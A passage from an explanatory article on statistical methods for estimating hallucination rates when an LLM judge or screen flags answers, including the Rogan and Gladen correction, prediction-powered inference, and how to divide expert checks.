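A single patient can therefore change the result by 10 points or more. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 missed cases reported 65%, and 25 or 40 missed cases would have changed the result only to 68% or 62%.

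They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people. When 10% of them had the definitive test, the corrected estimates of the screening test's overall accuracy were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people. The quality of the estimates depended on the number of missed cases found, and it stayed poor even with 60% of people verified if few of those were missed cases. A hallucination audit that finds 34 missed errors can estimate recall fairly reliably, but one that finds five, like the blind review in the cardiology study, gives only a rough estimate.

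### The Rogan and Gladen formula

A builder who already knows the screen's error rates can estimate prevalence without new expert labels. Rogan and Gladen gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they warn that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. The formula uses the screen's recall and its specificity, which is the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged. In the invented pile, specificity is 7,680 / 8,000 = 96%.

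The screen flags real hallucinations at a rate equal to its recall and sound answers at a rate of 1 − specificity. With f as the share of answers flagged, π as prevalence, r as recall and s as specificity,

f = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

For the invented pile, this is (0.16 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20, the true prevalence.

The denominator, r + s − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect screen and 0 for one that flags hallucinations and sound answers equally often. At 0 the formula fails because the flags contain no information about prevalence. A low J magnifies errors in the measured flag rate. A one-point error moves the estimate by 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

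The formula doesn't recover how the hallucinations are distributed across types, because it uses one recall figure for all of them. It also assumes that the screen has the same error rates on the new pile as on the one used to measure them. A new set of questions can change those rates even if the generator stays the same. If misconceptions made up 40% of the hallucinations and wrong numbers only 20%, the screen's recall would fall from 64% to 50%. The formula, still using 64%, would then estimate a prevalence of about 15% instead of the true 20%.

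### Error rates borrowed from another generator

Changing the generator can cause much larger errors in the estimate. The Helsinki study's labels allow a test on real answers. When Llama-3-8B judged its own answers with the factual-correctness prompt, its recall was 36.6% and its specificity 92.2%. It flagged 38 of Mistral's 300 answers, or 12.7%. With these three figures, the formula gives a hallucination rate of 17% for Mistral, while the human labels give 51%. The estimate is too low because Llama had lower recall (24%) and higher specificity on Mistral's answers than on its own.

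The formula can give an impossible prevalence. If the invented screen flagged only 3% of another generator's answers, for example, the estimate would be −1.7%. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The low estimate for Mistral is within that range, so this check does not reveal a problem with it.

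Comparisons between generators are even more fragile, since the correction can err in opposite directions for the two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, so the wrong ranking still appeared statistically clear.

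The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against using shared error rates. But shared error rates can mislead even without a clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. Estimates using shared error rates still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind Qwen, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero.

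Using separate error rates for each model does not make up for a judge this weak. With Mistral Large on the biology questions, the Rogan and Gladen formula with separate rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which at least accurately reflects how little information the judge provided.

### Dividing the experts' time

A builder with a fixed budget has to divide it between checking flagged answers, which adds hallucinations to the benchmark, and checking unflagged ones, which reveals hallucinations the screen missed.

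To estimate the total number of hallucinations as precisely as possible, the builder should divide the checks in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)) for each group, where N is the group's size and p its share of hallucinations. The result is 1,600 × 0.40 = 640 for the flagged answers and 8,400 × 0.28 = 2,352 for the unflagged ones. About 79% of the checks should go to unflagged answers, even though few of them contain hallucinations, because the group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate changes the estimated total by many answers.

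The table compares several ways to spend 1,000 checks. (The standard errors leave out a small reduction that comes from sampling a finite pile.)

| Flagged answers checked | Unflagged answers checked | Standard error of the total | Verified hallucinations expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | No estimate possible | 800 |
| 800 | 200 | 168 | 657 |
| 600 | 400 | 120 | 514 |
| 214 | 786 | 95 | 239 |

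The option with the most precise estimate yields less than a third as many verified hallucinations as the first option. Moving from 600 and 400 to the statistically best division would yield 275 fewer verified hallucinations and lower the standard error by only 25. Something like the third row is a sensible compromise for most benchmarks, but a builder who only wants to publish a hallucination rate would choose the last row.

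The builder needs rough values of p to use this rule, and a small pilot sample of each group can supply them.

### Finding rare types of error

A sample large enough to estimate the total number of missed hallucinations can be too small to estimate the number of a rare type. Suppose the 8,400 unflagged answers include 20 with an invented legal citation. A random sample of 400 would contain about one of them on average, and none 38% of the time. If experts found one, the estimate would be 21, and if they found two, it would be 42. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1,170 answers.

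When n random checks find no cases of a given type, that type could still make up as much as about 3/n of all the answers. For 400 checks, that is 0.75%, or roughly 60 of the 8,400 answers.

A targeted sample gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks if the builder can guess where the errors are. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged answers respond to questions about popular myths, and these contain 280 of the 320 missed misconceptions. Drawing 200 checks from those 1,000 answers and 200 from the other 7,400 lowers the standard error for missed misconceptions from 80 to 50. Each checked answer then has a weight of 5 in the first group and 37 in the second. Ignoring these weights would make misconceptions seem much more common than they are.

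Targeting one type of hallucination makes the estimates for the others less precise. If all the wrong numbers and names that the screen missed are among the other 7,400 answers, the standard error of their combined total rises from 89 to 118. The builder therefore has to decide which types matter most before drawing the sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

The audits described so far start from the screen's two groups. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a random sample of everything and use a model's labels to make the estimate more precise. Their method also covers medians and regression, but for a hallucination rate it has four steps:

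1. The judge labels every answer, and the builder calculates the share it flags.
2. Experts label a random sample of all the answers, flagged and unflagged alike.
3. On that sample, the builder subtracts the experts' hallucination rate from the judge's to find the judge's average error.
4. The builder subtracts this error from the share calculated in the first step.

In the invented pile, the judge flags 16% of the answers. In a random sample of 500, it would wrongly flag about 16 answers and miss about 36 hallucinations, so its rate would be about (36 − 16) / 500 = 4 percentage points too low. Adding those 4 points to 16% gives an estimate of 20%.

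The experts' labels remove the bias, and the judge's labels reduce random error. The 500 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 20% ± 3.5 points. Adding the judge's labels reduces the margin to ± 2.9 points, about what 730 expert labels would give. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the judge produces its labels, so the interval is valid even if the judge is inaccurate or biased.

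However, it can make the interval wider. A judge that flagged half the answers at random would raise the margin from 3.5 to 5.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's labels by a factor between 0 and 1. For a judge that guesses, the best factor is 0, so the estimate uses only the experts' labels. For the invented screen, the best factor is about 0.68, and the margin falls to 2.7 points.

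The experts' sample must represent the whole pile. If the builder used only the flagged answers, where the judge's rate is 20 points too high, the estimated prevalence would be 16 − 20 = −4%. The judge must also be independent of the labels used to correct it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A builder who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 500 expert labels can't use those labels to measure its error, because the judge will look more accurate on them than on the rest of the pile.

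### Reporting a judge's results

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a judge's score with the Rogan and Gladen formula and reporting a confidence interval with it. The interval has to reflect chance in two places, the answers that the judge grades and the human-labelled answers that supply its error rates. If the judge grades n answers, and people have labelled h hallucinations and g sound answers, the squared standard error is approximately

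[f(1 − f)/n + π²r(1 − r)/h + (1 − π)²s(1 − s)/g] / (r + s − 1)²

Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, so judging more answers cannot compensate for a small labelled set.

Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing h and g to narrow the interval. People first label a pilot set, such as 10 answers of each kind, and the builder then sets the ratio h / g to about f / (1 − f) × √((1 − r) / (1 − s)). For the invented pile and 200 labels, this gives 73 hallucinations and 127 sound answers, whereas a random sample would contain about 40 and 160. The margin falls from about 6.5 points to 6.0.

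This advice is hard to follow when building a benchmark, since nobody knows which answers are hallucinations until people have read them. More hallucinations are easiest to find among the flagged answers, but the screen has already caught all of those, so adding them to the labelled set would inflate the measured recall and bring back verification bias.

In simulations, Lee and colleagues used a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals built from the uncorrected scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

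They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the votes as labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

None of the seven judges the study tested on Chatbot Arena would have given a more precise estimate of the win rate than using the same human labels to estimate it directly. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected score to be more precise, and even then only when the true rate is near 50%. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on AlpacaEval.

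Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, criticise the use of the Rogan and Gladen formula. They prove that, for large samples, even the original prediction-powered method is more precise unless the judge is perfect. On three other sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with only about 40 to 50 labels each, the formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, making them nearly useless. The tuned prediction-powered method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

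The difference is smaller in the invented pile, where the screen is better and the labels more plentiful, but the order is the same.

| Method, with 500 expert labels | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen formula | ± 4.2 |
| Expert labels alone | ± 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 2.9 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ± 2.7 |
| 107 flagged and 393 unflagged answers, weighted | ± 2.6 |

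The last two rows are close because, as Chen and colleagues show for yes-or-no labels, the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to an estimator that measures the hallucination rate separately among flagged and unflagged answers, then weights the two rates by the number of answers in each group. The simple audit uses the same calculation, and the last row gains slightly more by choosing how many answers to check in each group. Chen and colleagues also outline an extension for judges whose error rates vary with the question or answer. It divides each correction by the answer's chance of being labelled, so it can also handle targeted samples.

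Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan and Gladen formula remains unbiased when the labelled answers contain a different share of errors from the new ones, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. This gives it one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which becomes biased in that situation. If the labels came from an earlier pile with a prevalence of 40%, prediction-powered inference would estimate 28% for the invented pile instead of 20%.

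This advantage matters only to a builder who reuses old labels, and the results from Helsinki and from Fiedler show that this is risky when the generator changes. Fiedler also shows that adapting the tuned method to borrowed error rates reduces it to the Rogan and Gladen formula, so a better formula cannot replace new labels. A builder who can label a random sample of the new pile should do so and use the weighted audit or the tuned method.

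Readers need enough detail to check whichever method is used. Fiedler asks for the method, the number of labelled answers, the models that produced them, the judge's two error rates, the value of J, and the sources of chance variation that the interval covers. When J is low or differs between models, he recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the formula that gives the most favourable result.

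### What weighting cannot repair

Of the estimated 720 hallucinations that the screen missed, the released set can include only the 34 that experts found in the audit. The other 686 remain unidentified. Counting each of the 15 sampled misconceptions 21 times can give misconceptions the right weight in a score, but it does not test a detector on any new ones. The set still contains only 95 of the 400 misconceptions, and finding another by random checks means reading about 26 unflagged answers.

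Weighting also multiplies the experts' mistakes. If experts overlook 20% of the hallucinations in the sample, the estimate falls from 720 to 576. False alarms can change the estimate by a similar amount at a much lower error rate, because almost all unflagged answers are sound. If experts wrongly label 2% of the sound answers in the sample as hallucinations, they add about seven false cases, and the estimate rises from 720 to about 874.

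The confidence intervals above don't account for such mistakes, because all the methods treat the experts' labels as correct. A second expert could remove many of the false alarms by checking the roughly 40 answers that the first marked as hallucinations. To find the hallucinations that the first expert missed, the second would have to check all the other answers too.
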